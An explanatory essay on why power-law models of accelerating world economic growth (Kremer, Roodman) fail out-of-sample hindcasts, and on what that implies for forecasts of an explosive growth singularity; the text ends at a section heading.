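# Why growth models that extrapolate historical acceleration can fail to reproduce the past, and what that means for forecasts of explosive growth

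## What is an accelerating growth model, and how is it tested on the past?

An accelerating growth model mathematically describes an economy that grows faster the larger it gets. Since 1960 researchers have fitted such models to data on world population and output, first over centuries and later over millennia. The models are appealing because the world economy, which took centuries to double in the Middle Ages, now doubles in about two decades. But when run forward from today, they predict growth rates far above any the world economy has reached, and soon afterwards infinite output. A natural test is to start a model at an earlier date and compare its predictions with the history that followed.

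Output here means gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. In *On the probability of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) assembled a GWP series that runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living at subsistence on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figures are educated guesses. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so GWP grew mainly because population did.

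Under exponential growth, the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay fixed. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, whatever its size. Under superexponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Roodman's figures show this pattern over the long run. The doubling that began in 1 CE took roughly 1,100 years, the one that began in 1600 took a little over 200, and the one that began in 2000 took 19. But the doubling that began in 1950 took only 15 years, less than the one that began in 2000, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the pattern.

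### The power-law model

The simplest equation with this behaviour is the power-law growth model:

g = s × Y^B

Y is GWP, g is its growth rate, and s is a constant that sets the overall pace. B, the scale effect, sets how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. If B is 0.5, the growth rate doubles when the economy quadruples. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles when the economy doubles. The equation goes back to *Doomsday* (1960), in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot applied it to world population. The economist Michael Kremer and later Roodman connected it to standard growth theory.

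The equation is much easier to handle using 1/g instead of g, because 1/g falls in a straight line over time. Since g is proportional to Y^B, each 1% increase in Y reduces 1/g by about B%. Over a short time, Y grows by the fraction g per year, so 1/g shrinks by the fraction B × g per year. Multiplying that fraction by 1/g gives the absolute decrease, which is B per year whatever the growth rate.

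When that line reaches zero, g is infinite. This date is the singularity, and from a starting growth rate g it lies

1/(B × g)

years ahead. At 3% growth, 1/g is 33.3; with B at 0.5 it loses half a point a year and runs out after about 67 years. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, put the singularity about 200 years away for an economy growing at 1%, which is what the formula gives for the same B. Halve the starting growth rate and the wait doubles, so an error in that one number matters a great deal.

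The size of the economy after t years is Y = Y₀ × (1 − t/T)^(−1/B), where Y₀ is the starting size and T is the number of years from the start to the singularity. With B at 0.5, the economy quadruples each time the time left before the singularity halves. The table compares this case with an economy that keeps growing at 3%.

| Years from start | Growth rate, power law | Size, power law (start = 1) | Size, steady 3% (start = 1) |
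|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 | 7.2 |

The two economies are hard to tell apart for the first twenty years, which is one reason a short run of data cannot show which equation is right. In the accelerating economy, successive doublings take 19.5, 13.8 and 9.8 years. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 67 years.

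Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies the same equation as a model of AI capabilities and argues that some neglected limit will probably take over before the singularity. He thinks the model can still be good if it fits a substantial period before then. He also shows that superexponential growth need not have a singularity. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size, doublings keep speeding up forever, yet output stays finite at every date. So evidence that growth has accelerated is not by itself evidence for a power law, and the 67 years depend on the power law.

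### Why anyone extrapolates the curve

Explosive growth is a more practical threshold than infinity. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as GWP growth of more than 30% a year, and Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, use the same cut-off. At 30% a year, the economy doubles in under three years. In the table, growth passes this threshold around year 60.

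Such a number is worth taking seriously because growth has already risen about a hundredfold. By Davidson's dating, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Under a power law with B at 0.5, the first of those tenfold rises takes 6,000 years and the second takes 600, which is fairly close to the record. The next rise, to 30%, takes only 60 years, so counting from Davidson's date it was due in the 1960s, but GWP grew about 5% a year then. Income per person at the frontier, meaning the richest and most technologically advanced countries, has grown at a fairly steady 2% or so a year for about 150 years. Davidson gives some weight to both trends, favoring the steady one for near-term forecasts and giving the accelerating one more weight the more distant the date.

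### Where the parameters come from

Running a power law over a stretch of history requires choosing s and B first. One way is calibration, which means picking values that make the model match selected facts. Two growth rates are enough. In Roodman's series, GWP grew about 0.13% a year from 1600 to 1700 and about 3.65% a year from 2000 to 2019, when the economy was some 140 times larger. The only B consistent with both rates is about 0.68. The resulting model matches these two rates by construction, so the match is not evidence for the model.

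Roodman also simulated an economy with several inputs, including capital, population and technology. He took many of its settings from other studies and from present-day spending shares, then chose the starting stocks so that output would explode around 1800. The simulation shows that one unchanging set of equations can produce near-stasis followed by sudden takeoff, but it isn't evidence that those equations would have predicted the date.

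Statistical estimation uses the whole series. The analyst finds the parameter values that make the observed history most probable, along with their margin of error. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from 35 observations between 10,000 BCE and 2019, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. His version of the model also includes random shocks, so it produces a distribution of singularity dates, with a median of 2047.

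That is much sooner than 67 years away, and the slightly higher B explains only a small part of the difference. At 2019's GWP, Roodman's estimated equation gives growth of roughly 7% a year, but the world economy had actually averaged about 3.5% since 2010. Keeping B at 0.55 but calibrating s to the actual rate would put the singularity just after 2070. The forecast therefore shifts by more than twenty years depending on whether s is set from the long record or from the present growth rate. The estimated version uses more data, but its projection starts from a growth rate about double the real one.

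### Fit and hindcast

A claim that a model "fits history" may rest on an in-sample test, which compares the model with the data used to fit it, or an out-of-sample test, which uses data left out of the fitting. A hindcast starts the model at a past date and compares its output with what happened afterwards. It is out-of-sample only if the parameters were also estimated on data from before that date. A run that begins in 1600 is not out-of-sample if B was estimated on data through 2019, because that estimate reflects the Industrial Revolution.

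Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, ran tests of both kinds. When he fitted the model to the full series since 10,000 BCE and simulated 10,000 alternative histories, actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. That is a good fit, though he notes that full-sample checks test only whether history is surprising given that it happened. A popular way of plotting the result makes the fit look even better. Roodman spaces the years on the horizontal axis by their distance from 2047, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before that date lie equally far apart. With GWP also on a logarithmic scale, a power law becomes a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it. The singularity date is already built into the axis, and a century of unusual growth takes up very little space.

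Roodman ran the stricter test by fitting the model only to data through 1700, simulating many paths from 1700 to 1820, and checking where the real 1820 figure of $741 billion fell among them. He repeated this for other dates, each time fitting the model only to earlier observations. Compared with the simulations, nineteenth-century growth was surprisingly high and recent growth low.

Even this procedure is lenient in one respect. Each prediction starts from the actual GWP of the previous date, so an error in one period does not carry over into the next. Without these restarts, a model run from 1600 to the present would carry its errors forward. If its growth rate depends on size, predicting too low a GWP early on would also lower every later growth rate, and the error would compound.

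A growth curve can fit past population closely and still forecast it badly. The curve that von Foerster and colleagues published, as restated in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), gives population as 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, with that number raised to the power 0.99. It matched population estimates from 400 CE to 1958 extremely well. For 2000 it gives about 6.9 billion people, respectably close to the actual 6.1 billion after four decades. For 2019 it gives about 23 billion, when there were actually 7.6 billion.

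The difficulty of a hindcast depends heavily on its starting date. In Roodman's series, GWP growth averaged 0.13% a year between 1600 and 1700 and 0.52% between 1700 and 1820. A model that starts in 1600, before the industrial takeoff, has to produce this fourfold rise in the growth rate from its own equation. If the run starts in 1750, at the beginning of the takeoff, with a growth rate taken from around that time, much of the rise is already in the input, and the model only has to continue an acceleration already under way. Success from 1750 is therefore weak evidence that a model can account for the takeoff.

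In models fitted to population data, the predicted date of the singularity can depend heavily on whether the data come from before or after the takeoff in growth. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) fits a model closely related to the power law, in which the growth rate has one constant part and one part proportional to population. The curve fitted to data from 10,000 BCE to 1700 reaches its singularity in the year 3130. The curve for 1700 to 2000 has the same form but different constants, and reaches its singularity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the onset of the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. Someone who fitted the first curve in 1700 could not have derived the second from it.

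## Why do these models make growth speed up, and how are they fitted?

Economists use a feedback loop between people and ideas to explain why a larger economy should grow faster, which a curve fitted to population figures does not do. A larger population produces more inventions, such as better tools and crops, which raise output. While most people live near subsistence, the extra output feeds more children instead of making anyone much richer. The larger population then produces inventions even faster.

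The loop depends on an unusual property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. Any number of farmers can copy a better plough, whereas two farmers can't use the same ox at the same time. Designing the plough takes the same work however many people later use it, so if the number of potential inventors doubles, everyone can share twice as many inventions.

The demographer Ronald Lee put the loop into equations in 1988, combining Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits population with the economist Ester Boserup's view that crowding forces people to adopt new techniques. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, kept Malthus's view but objected to Boserup's. If need drove invention, he argued, rising incomes should have slowed it, yet incomes and the pace of invention rose together over most of history. He assumed instead that each person has a small chance of inventing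 something, so more people means more inventions even when nobody is under pressure.

### Deriving the power law

Kremer's simplest model starts from a production function, which relates output to what goes into it:

Y = A × P^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology, P is population, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling A doubles output. Doubling P less than doubles output, because the amount of land is fixed. If α is 2/3, output rises by about 59%.

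For population, Kremer assumes that numbers adjust immediately until output per person equals a fixed subsistence income, m. Output per person is A / P^(1−α), so

A = m × P^(1−α)

With α at 2/3, doubling technology lets the same land support eight times as many people. The growth rate of population is 1/(1−α) times that of technology, or three times in this case.

The last piece is the idea equation:

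growth rate of A = c × P

It contains two assumptions. Each person's chance of inventing something, c, doesn't depend on how many other people there are. And an invention raises technology by the same percentage whether technology is primitive or advanced.

Putting the idea equation into the population rule gives

growth rate of P = c × P / (1 − α)

Since everyone earns m, output is always m × P. GWP therefore grows at the same rate as population, and replacing P with Y/m gives

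g = [c / ((1 − α) × m)] × Y

This is the power law with B = 1 and s equal to the bracketed expression. If technology grew at a fixed rate instead, the same population rule would produce ordinary exponential growth, so the acceleration comes from the idea equation.

Kremer checked the result against estimates of world population going back a million years. In his basic regression, the growth rate rises by 0.524 percentage points for each additional billion people, and the intercept is close to zero, as the theory requires. The table applies that coefficient to some of his data.

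| Date | Population (millions) | Actual growth to next date (% a year) | Growth at 0.524% per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.0021 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

This comparison uses the same data the model was fitted to, and some of the errors are large. Still, with only one coefficient, the model roughly matches a more than four-hundredfold rise in the growth rate. After 1960, growth slows while population keeps rising, which the simple model cannot produce. Kremer attributes the slowdown to richer families having fewer children, and notes that without the slowdown his equation would give an infinite population in finite time.

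### How much the result depends on the idea equation

The assumption that each invention adds a constant percentage is a strong one. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more flexible equation, which Kremer also worked through:

yearly increase in A = c × P^ψ × A^φ

Here ψ measures how research output responds to the number of people, and φ measures how it responds to existing technology. With both at 1, this is the original idea equation. If φ is below 1, a constant population produces a falling percentage rate of progress. Combined with the production function and subsistence income, the new equation gives population growth proportional to P^B, where

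B = ψ − (1 − α) × (1 − φ)

If ψ is 1 and φ is 0, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With α at 2/3, B falls only to 2/3. Growth still accelerates, because the population of inventors grows fast enough to outweigh the declining percentage gain from each invention. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) gives a similar example, in which technology alone would grow more slowly than exponentially and population alone exponentially, but together they reach a singularity.

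But the loop does not have to produce a singularity. In Lee's version, the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels, so growth can speed up forever without reaching a singularity, as in Ord's logarithmic case. Roodman points out that Kremer reintroduced the singularity by changing the equations.

ψ and φ can't be estimated separately from the population record, because many pairs of values give the same B. For example, technology's growth might depend only on the existing level of technology and not on population, which would require ψ to be 0 and φ to be about 4. Kremer rejects this because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War. If φ were 4, that doubling would have made technology grow eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened.

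Kremer found more direct evidence in regions that lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas largely separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed more technology. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometer, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was about the same as mainland Australia's, but by his account its people lacked several mainland technologies, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Flinders Island's last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, the four regions still inhabited would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking technologically in order of size.

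Four regions make a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The model also fits the regions' ranking much better than their population densities. To get the Old World from its density in 10,000 BCE to its density in 1500, Kremer needed growth of 3.35% a year per billion people, over six times the coefficient from his regression. The regression's 0.524% per billion is too low because a world of 4 million people would then grow by only 0.002% a year, and the singularity would be nearly 48,000 years away by the formula 1/(B × g). Even with the higher coefficient, the model predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, about a sixth of Kremer's estimate.

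### Steady growth as a special case

Kremer's loop includes only people and technology. Modern growth models also include capital, such as factories, and human capital, meaning skills and education. Each input is either endogenous, meaning its growth depends on what happens inside the model, or exogenous, meaning the modeler fixes its growth rate.

Roodman uses a simple example to show how growth speeds up when every input is endogenous. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, human capital and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labor, capital and human capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times the output to reinvest, each input gains four units in the next generation, going from 2 to 6. Because all inputs have tripled, output grows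 ninefold to 36, compared with fourfold growth in the first generation.

Steady growth requires the feedback to balance exactly, which in the one-variable power law means that B is zero. With several inputs, a combination of exponents has to meet an equally exact condition. One of these exponents describes research returns. At zero, a given investment adds the same amount to technology however advanced it already is, and below zero it adds less as technology advances. With the illustrative settings in Roodman's paper, steady growth is possible only if this exponent is exactly −9. He calculates that it is about −3, using US data for 1930–2015 assembled by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. So in this framework, the economy can still explode even if ideas become much harder to find.

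The modeled economy can also decay, because factories wear out and societies lose knowledge. In Roodman's simulation, every input except population starts at 0.03117. If those inputs start at 0.03107 instead, about 0.3% lower, the economy never takes off. Whether and when such an economy explodes can depend on differences far too small to detect in historical data.

Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids both outcomes by setting the growth of labor and technology outside the model. Suppose each grows 1% a year and capital has an exponent of 0.3. Capital grows out of output, but it has diminishing returns on its own, so it can't drive growth upward indefinitely. The economy settles at growth of about 2.4% a year, a rate determined entirely by the two outside growth rates and the exponent. Roodman credits Jones with pointing out that such models assume steady growth instead of explaining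 it.

Still, a theory of growth should explain why income per person at the frontier has risen so steadily. Jones's own answer is the semi-endogenous growth model, which relies on population growth and treats labor as the exogenous input. If φ is below 1 and population grows at a constant rate n, technology's growth rate settles at ψ × n / (1 − φ). With ψ at 1, φ at 1/2 and population growing 1% a year, technology grows 2% a year. Roodman replies that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person.

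This is a fair objection to the simplest form of Jones's account, but it doesn't show that the accelerating loop still operates. Roodman's result depends on every important input responding to output. In richer countries, extra output no longer leads to more people, so the mathematical rarity of steady growth is weak evidence that it won't continue.

### Adding random shocks

To fit the historical record, Roodman returned to a single variable, GWP. He shows that when an economy with several interdependent inputs approaches a singularity, all the inputs that explode do so together, and each follows a power law more and more closely. This justifies using one variable near an explosion. The argument is weaker, as Roodman acknowledges, for the millennia when income per person barely moved, because explaining that stability requires at least two variables, population and technology.

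His equation adds constant decay and random shocks to the power law. Written in terms of the growth rate, it is

dY/Y = (s × Y^B + δ) dt + σ × Y^(B/2) dW

The left side is the proportional change in GWP over a very short time, dt. The term s × Y^B is the power law. The constant δ is usually negative and accounts for depreciation. dW is a random shock, as likely to be positive as negative, and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. In a simulated history, shocks could represent a plague that delays growth for centuries or the wheel being invented a thousand years early.

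Roodman chose the form of the random term mainly because it makes the equation solvable. This form makes shocks grow with Y^(B/2), so with his preferred B, the typical yearly shock is about 19 times as large in 2019 as in 10,000 BCE. There is no obvious historical reason for this pattern, and he warns that the restriction may distort the model's estimate of how random economic history has been.

The shocks matter because of how Kremer estimated B. He used nonlinear least squares, which fits the curve that minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual growth over each interval. This method adds a single error to each interval, as if the shock had no effect on growth within it. But in an accelerating economy, a shock changes the economy's size and therefore every later growth rate.

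Suppose B is 1 and an economy is growing 1% a year, with growth accelerating so that it would double in 50 years. A shock that makes it 10% larger at the start leaves it 22% larger at the end than it would have been, while one that makes it 10% smaller leaves it 18% smaller. Both effects grow over time, but the positive one grows more. Over the long gaps in ancient data, this can produce many moderate outcomes and a few enormous ones, which a simple error term doesn't capture. Kremer knew that modeling shocks explicitly would bring further complications. He weighted intervals by their length but did not model how shocks build up within them.

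Roodman's equation models shocks as arriving continuously, so it gives a probability for each GWP figure given the previous one, whether the gap is ten years or five thousand. He fits it by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the whole series most probable. To compare this method with nonlinear least squares, he generated artificial histories from his own equation and tried to recover B from each one. The least squares estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for maximum likelihood, but were only 0.019 too high on average. Maximum likelihood therefore mostly improves precision. Roodman admits that his method was bound to do well in this test, because the artificial data came from his own model.

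### The estimates

For world population up to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. Extending the data to 1980 lowered the estimate to 1.03. When he gave all intervals equal weight, he got 0.91 for the shorter period and 1.43 for the longer one. He advised taking these figures "with a grain of salt", because a wide range of values fits the data almost equally well. The estimates are consistent with the simple model's value of 1 but don't establish it.

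Roodman's preferred estimate of B, 0.55, excludes data from before 10,000 BCE, partly because those figures are speculative and partly because language may have changed how innovation works. After 1950 he uses one observation per decade, because ordinary booms and slumps in yearly data can hide the long-run relationship. Other combinations of starting date and spacing give values of B between 0.43 and 0.63.

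At a growth rate of 2% a year, about that of world population in 1960, the singularity is 41 years away with Kremer's B of 1.22 and 91 years away with Roodman's 0.55. The small bias in least squares can't account for the difference between the two estimates. The switch from population to GWP can't either, because Roodman's method also gives roughly 0.5 for population. The remaining explanations are the period covered, the weighting of the data and the treatment of shocks, but the published estimates don't show how much each contributes.

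Roodman's median singularity date, 2047, has a standard error of 8 years. He had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible without making it inevitable, but starting from 2019's GWP, the chance of never exploding is about 1 in 10^69. Both figures assume that the equation is correct. The standard error reflects uncertainty about the parameters but doesn't cover the mismatch with recent growth. Calibrating s to actual growth, as in the earlier calculation, moves the date by about three standard errors.

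Roodman also converts his estimate of B into a research-returns exponent of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, which suggests roughly constant returns over the past 12,000 years. But the US data for 1930–2015 gave an exponent of −3, which corresponds to a B of about 0.15 if we run his conversion in reverse. At 3.5% growth, the singularity would then be about 190 years away, compared with 52 years for a B of 0.55. The conversion is approximate and assumes that all inputs, including population, respond to output. Even so, the date depends heavily on whether the long historical average or the modern research record is the better guide to B.

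### What Roodman takes the infinity to mean

Like Ord, Roodman thinks that something missing from the model will become important before output reaches infinity. He borrows an interpretation from the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who studied similar curves in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They argue that singularities never occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

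Roodman suggests several candidates for the missing factor. In the equation, each innovation spreads instantly, but real innovations take time to adopt. Delays would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous, and he considers AI the most plausible route to such a boom. The model assumes that people keep investing the same way no matter how drastically their circumstances change. It also leaves out the limited flow of energy and natural resources that production needs.

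Roodman tested the resource limit in a version of his simulation where nature slowly replenishes resources and production uses them up. At first the growing stock of resources brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. Then the economy exhausts the stock and output collapses to nearly zero. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, since people would probably respond before it was too late. The simulation still shows that a model can accelerate as history did and then crash.

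He therefore reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could grow explosively or collapse. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2047. The resource simulation uses the same kind of feedback but ends in collapse, so we can't tell from the feedback alone which outcome to expect.

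## How well do they predict each period from the data before it?

Roodman's hindcast predicts gross world product at each date using only earlier data. Its predictions are too low for the Industrial Revolution and too high for the decades since 1990.

The test covers 14 dates: 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870, 1913, 1940, every tenth year from 1950 to 2010, and 2019. For each date, Roodman ran 10,000 simulated paths, varying the parameter values slightly between them to reflect uncertainty in the estimates. The test cannot start much earlier because the fitting procedure often fails with so few data points. Roodman found that the procedure became stable only around 1500.

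Actual GWP in 1820 was higher than 95% of the paths simulated from the 24 figures through 1700. The prediction for 1870 included the faster growth since 1700, but actual GWP was still above the 90th percentile, as it was again in 1913. In 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019, actual GWP was low in the simulated range, around the 25th percentile according to Nicholas Joseph's summary of the work in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research.

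The growth rates show the size of the misses more clearly. The right-hand column of the table gives the growth rate that the power law predicts without shocks, starting from actual GWP at the beginning of each period. These predictions use Roodman's preferred estimates, which draw on all the data through 2019, so this is an easier test than the hindcast.

| Period | Actual GWP growth (% a year) | Growth from the fitted equation (% a year) |
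|---|---|---|
| 1600–1700 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 1913–1940 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1940–1950 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 1950–1960 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6 | 7.4 |

The equation predicts too little growth in every period from 1700 to 1980 except the 1940s, and too much in every period since. For 1870–1913 it predicts well under half the actual rate. The recent gap has not closed since 2019. The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026) projects world growth of 2.5% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027. The UN does not calculate world output exactly as Roodman does, but that can't explain a gap this large.

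### Why a run of misses matters

A single result above the 90th percentile would be weak evidence against a model, because even a correct model has a 77% chance of producing at least one such result across 14 predictions.

Three results in a row above the 90th percentile are much less likely. If the results are independent and each is equally likely to fall at any percentile, the chance that three particular results all exceed the 90th is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A run of three can begin at any of 12 places in a series of 14, so the chance of at least one such run is at most 1.2%, or about 1.1% after allowing for overlaps.

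This probability is only a rough estimate. Three results in a row below the 10th percentile would have looked just as odd, and counting those as well roughly doubles it. Even a correct model would give only approximately uniform percentiles when its parameters are estimated from two dozen uncertain figures. But the three high results cover 1700 to 1913, the period a skeptic would have picked before seeing any results, and for three dates chosen in advance the probability is 1 in 1,000.

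The low results since 1990 are weaker evidence on their own, because even if the model were correct, four given results would all fall in the lower half of its predicted distribution about one time in 16.

Misses on the same side matter because Roodman's equation treats shocks as independent, so one century's luck has no bearing on the next. Each prediction also starts again from actual GWP with updated parameters. If growth is still too high for the model three times in a row, the most likely explanation is a lasting influence that the equation omits. Misses on the same side also affect forecasts more, because they accumulate over a century instead of partly canceling as alternating misses do. In all the recent misses, growth was slower than the model predicted, which is evidence against a date as early as 2047.

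Roodman also applied two tests to the percentiles from his full-sample fit. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100. His preferred fit passes, with a p-value of 0.489, which means that a correct model would produce a spread at least this uneven about half the time. But this test ignores the order of the percentiles. The second test checks whether each percentile is correlated with the one before it, and the fit fails, with a p-value of 0.007.

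He suspects the fit may pass the first test only because the sample has just 35 observations. When he uses yearly data after 1950, which raises the number to 97, the model fails both tests.

Steady exponential growth still describes the past 12,000 years poorly. Roodman tested it on the same data and decisively rejected it. But Joseph points out that an exponential trend fits the last 70 years quite well, and says he is unsure which of the two trends is relevant for predicting the future.

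### Why the full-sample fit looks better

In the full-sample simulation, actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which seems inconsistent with the hindcast. However, the simulation's parameters already reflect the Industrial Revolution. It also runs from 10,000 BCE without correction, so its paths spread widely. In one set of 20 paths that Roodman plotted, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. Because the explosion dates differ by thousands of years, a century of unusually fast growth barely changes actual GWP's percentile.

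By 2019 the percentile is almost useless as a test. The median path from 10,000 BCE explodes in 1527, with a standard error of 3,263 years. The formula and estimates in Roodman's technical paper imply that about 57% of paths have reached infinity by 2019, so any finite GWP must rank at or below roughly the 43rd percentile. By the same calculation, a world economy one-tenth the actual size would have ranked only about one percentile point lower.

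The hindcast is more sensitive because it restarts each prediction from actual GWP. Its simulated paths have only a few decades, or at most 120 years, to spread out, so a mistake in the growth rate is easier to see.

The 1527 date is also a failure, since it puts infinite output about three centuries before industrial growth became obvious. But the prediction was imprecise because its standard error is large, so it mainly shows that a model started in 10,000 BCE is of little use for predicting when growth would take off.

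### Longer records and income per person

Roodman also fitted the model to data from 1 million BCE onward. From that starting point, the model gives a 97.8% chance that the economy never takes off. In his plot of 99 simulated paths, only one achieves sustained growth.

The cause is the constant decay term in his equation. In this fit, growth outweighs decay only when GWP exceeds about $77 million a year. The series begins at $50 million, representing 125,000 people living at subsistence, so the typical economy shrinks from the start. It needs a run of favorable shocks to pass the threshold.

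This result depends heavily on how many recent data points the fit includes. The 97.8% chance of no takeoff comes from using yearly figures after 1950. With one figure per decade, the threshold falls to about $45 million, just below the starting point, and the chance of no takeoff falls to 61.1%. Its standard error is about 51 percentage points, so the estimate is consistent with almost any probability. Dropping the three earliest data points as well makes the chance of no takeoff negligible.

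When Roodman fits the model to world income per person since 10,000 BCE, the median path explodes in 6822 BCE. For France, his stand-in for the richest economies, it explodes in 6674 BCE.

Income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose very quickly. In Roodman's series, the world average was $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and only $658 in 1700. A model whose growth rate depends only on the level of income has trouble producing both near-zero growth at $400 and rapid growth soon after income passes $658. At $400, the fitted equation gives growth of about 0.02% a year, nearly a hundred times the rate in the series between 10,000 and 5000 BCE.

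That comparison is rougher than it looks, because Roodman used population to interpolate the income figures between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. The French figures for 10,000 and 5000 BCE are the world figures converted to a different price base. Still, any plausible series stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply, and the model can't reproduce that shape.

### Roodman's replies

Roodman offers two explanations for the 97.8%. One is that the model is roughly right and humanity was lucky. People would write papers about economic growth only in a history where the economy took off, so researchers will always find a takeoff in their past, however unlikely it was. Roodman links this form of survivorship bias to the anthropic principle, the idea that we can only observe conditions that allow observers to exist.

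The argument is a reasonable reply to the 97.8%, but the need for observers doesn't explain why, in the hindcast, growth was surprisingly fast in the nineteenth century or why it has been surprisingly slow since. Economists could have existed in 1913 if GWP had been a third lower, and they could exist today if it had grown 7% a year since 2010.

His other explanation is that the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is". Its only variable is GWP, so it leaves out the Malthusian feedback between income and population, and nothing in the model corrects a simulated path that drifts away. The fit also spans the emergence of language, which was one of his reasons for preferring data from 10,000 BCE onward. He gives a similar reply about income per person. People can invest output in tools, children or research, but income per person is a ratio that depends on both output and population,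 so a one-variable model suits it poorly.

These are good reasons to give little weight to the fits that start in 1 million BCE or use income per person. That still leaves the fit to GWP since 10,000 BCE, the one that did badly in the hindcast. That model also omits the Malthusian feedback, although the feedback operated during most of the period.

Roodman concludes from the hindcast that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that his model is not flexible enough to accommodate an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution. He considers it a virtue that the model can be used to measure its own shortcomings. He thinks it is hard to know whether the slowdown behind the recent low results is permanent or a pause of a century or so, because earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

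### Does the singularity date stay put?

A power law without shocks has one singularity date, so a calculation from any point along the curve should give the same date. If the date keeps moving when it is calculated from later data, the economy isn't following the curve.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made this check using economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output. For the period from about 0 to 500 CE, the predicted singularity falls between 1700 and 2000. For 500 to 1000 CE, it falls around 2100, and for 1300 to 1950, it falls in the late twentieth century.

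These results are partly encouraging for the power law. An error of a few centuries isn't bad for a forecast made more than a thousand years ahead, and the long stretch from 1300 to 1950 implies roughly the same date. But that date has passed, and AI Impacts found that growth fell substantially behind the trend during the twentieth century and that the acceleration reversed over the last 50 years.

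Roodman's formula for the median explosion date allows a similar check on his model. The table shows the dates the formula gives for actual GWP in several years, with his preferred estimates held fixed.

| Starting year | Median explosion date |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1527 |
| 1 CE | about 1220 |
| 1000 | about 1965 |
| 1700 | about 2195 |
| 1913 | about 2080 |
| 1980 | about 2037 |
| 2019 | 2047 |

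Slow growth in the first millennium made the predicted explosion date more than seven centuries later. Industrialization then made it about a century and a half earlier, and since 1980 it has moved ten years later. A model with random shocks should produce some movement, but the early shift is too large to dismiss. If we take the estimates as exact, a path starting from actual GWP in 1 CE has less than a 2% chance of reaching 2019 without exploding. The reassuring percentile for 2019 therefore depends on starting the simulation in 10,000 BCE.

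The date also changes when the model is refitted. Roodman got a median explosion date of 2031 when he fitted the model to the same series but stopped in 2000. Adding the next 19 years of data moved the date 16 years later, to 2047. When he used DeLong's data instead, also stopping in 2000, the date was 2022.

A fit can look much better if it ends before the slowdown. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports an almost perfect match between world output from 1 to 1973 CE and a curve in which output is inversely proportional to the square of the time remaining, which is the power law with B at 0.5. In Roodman's series, GWP grew 5.1% a year from 1960 to 1973 but only 3.4% a year from 1973 to 2019, so the comparison stops just before growth slowed instead of accelerating as the curve predicts.

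### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

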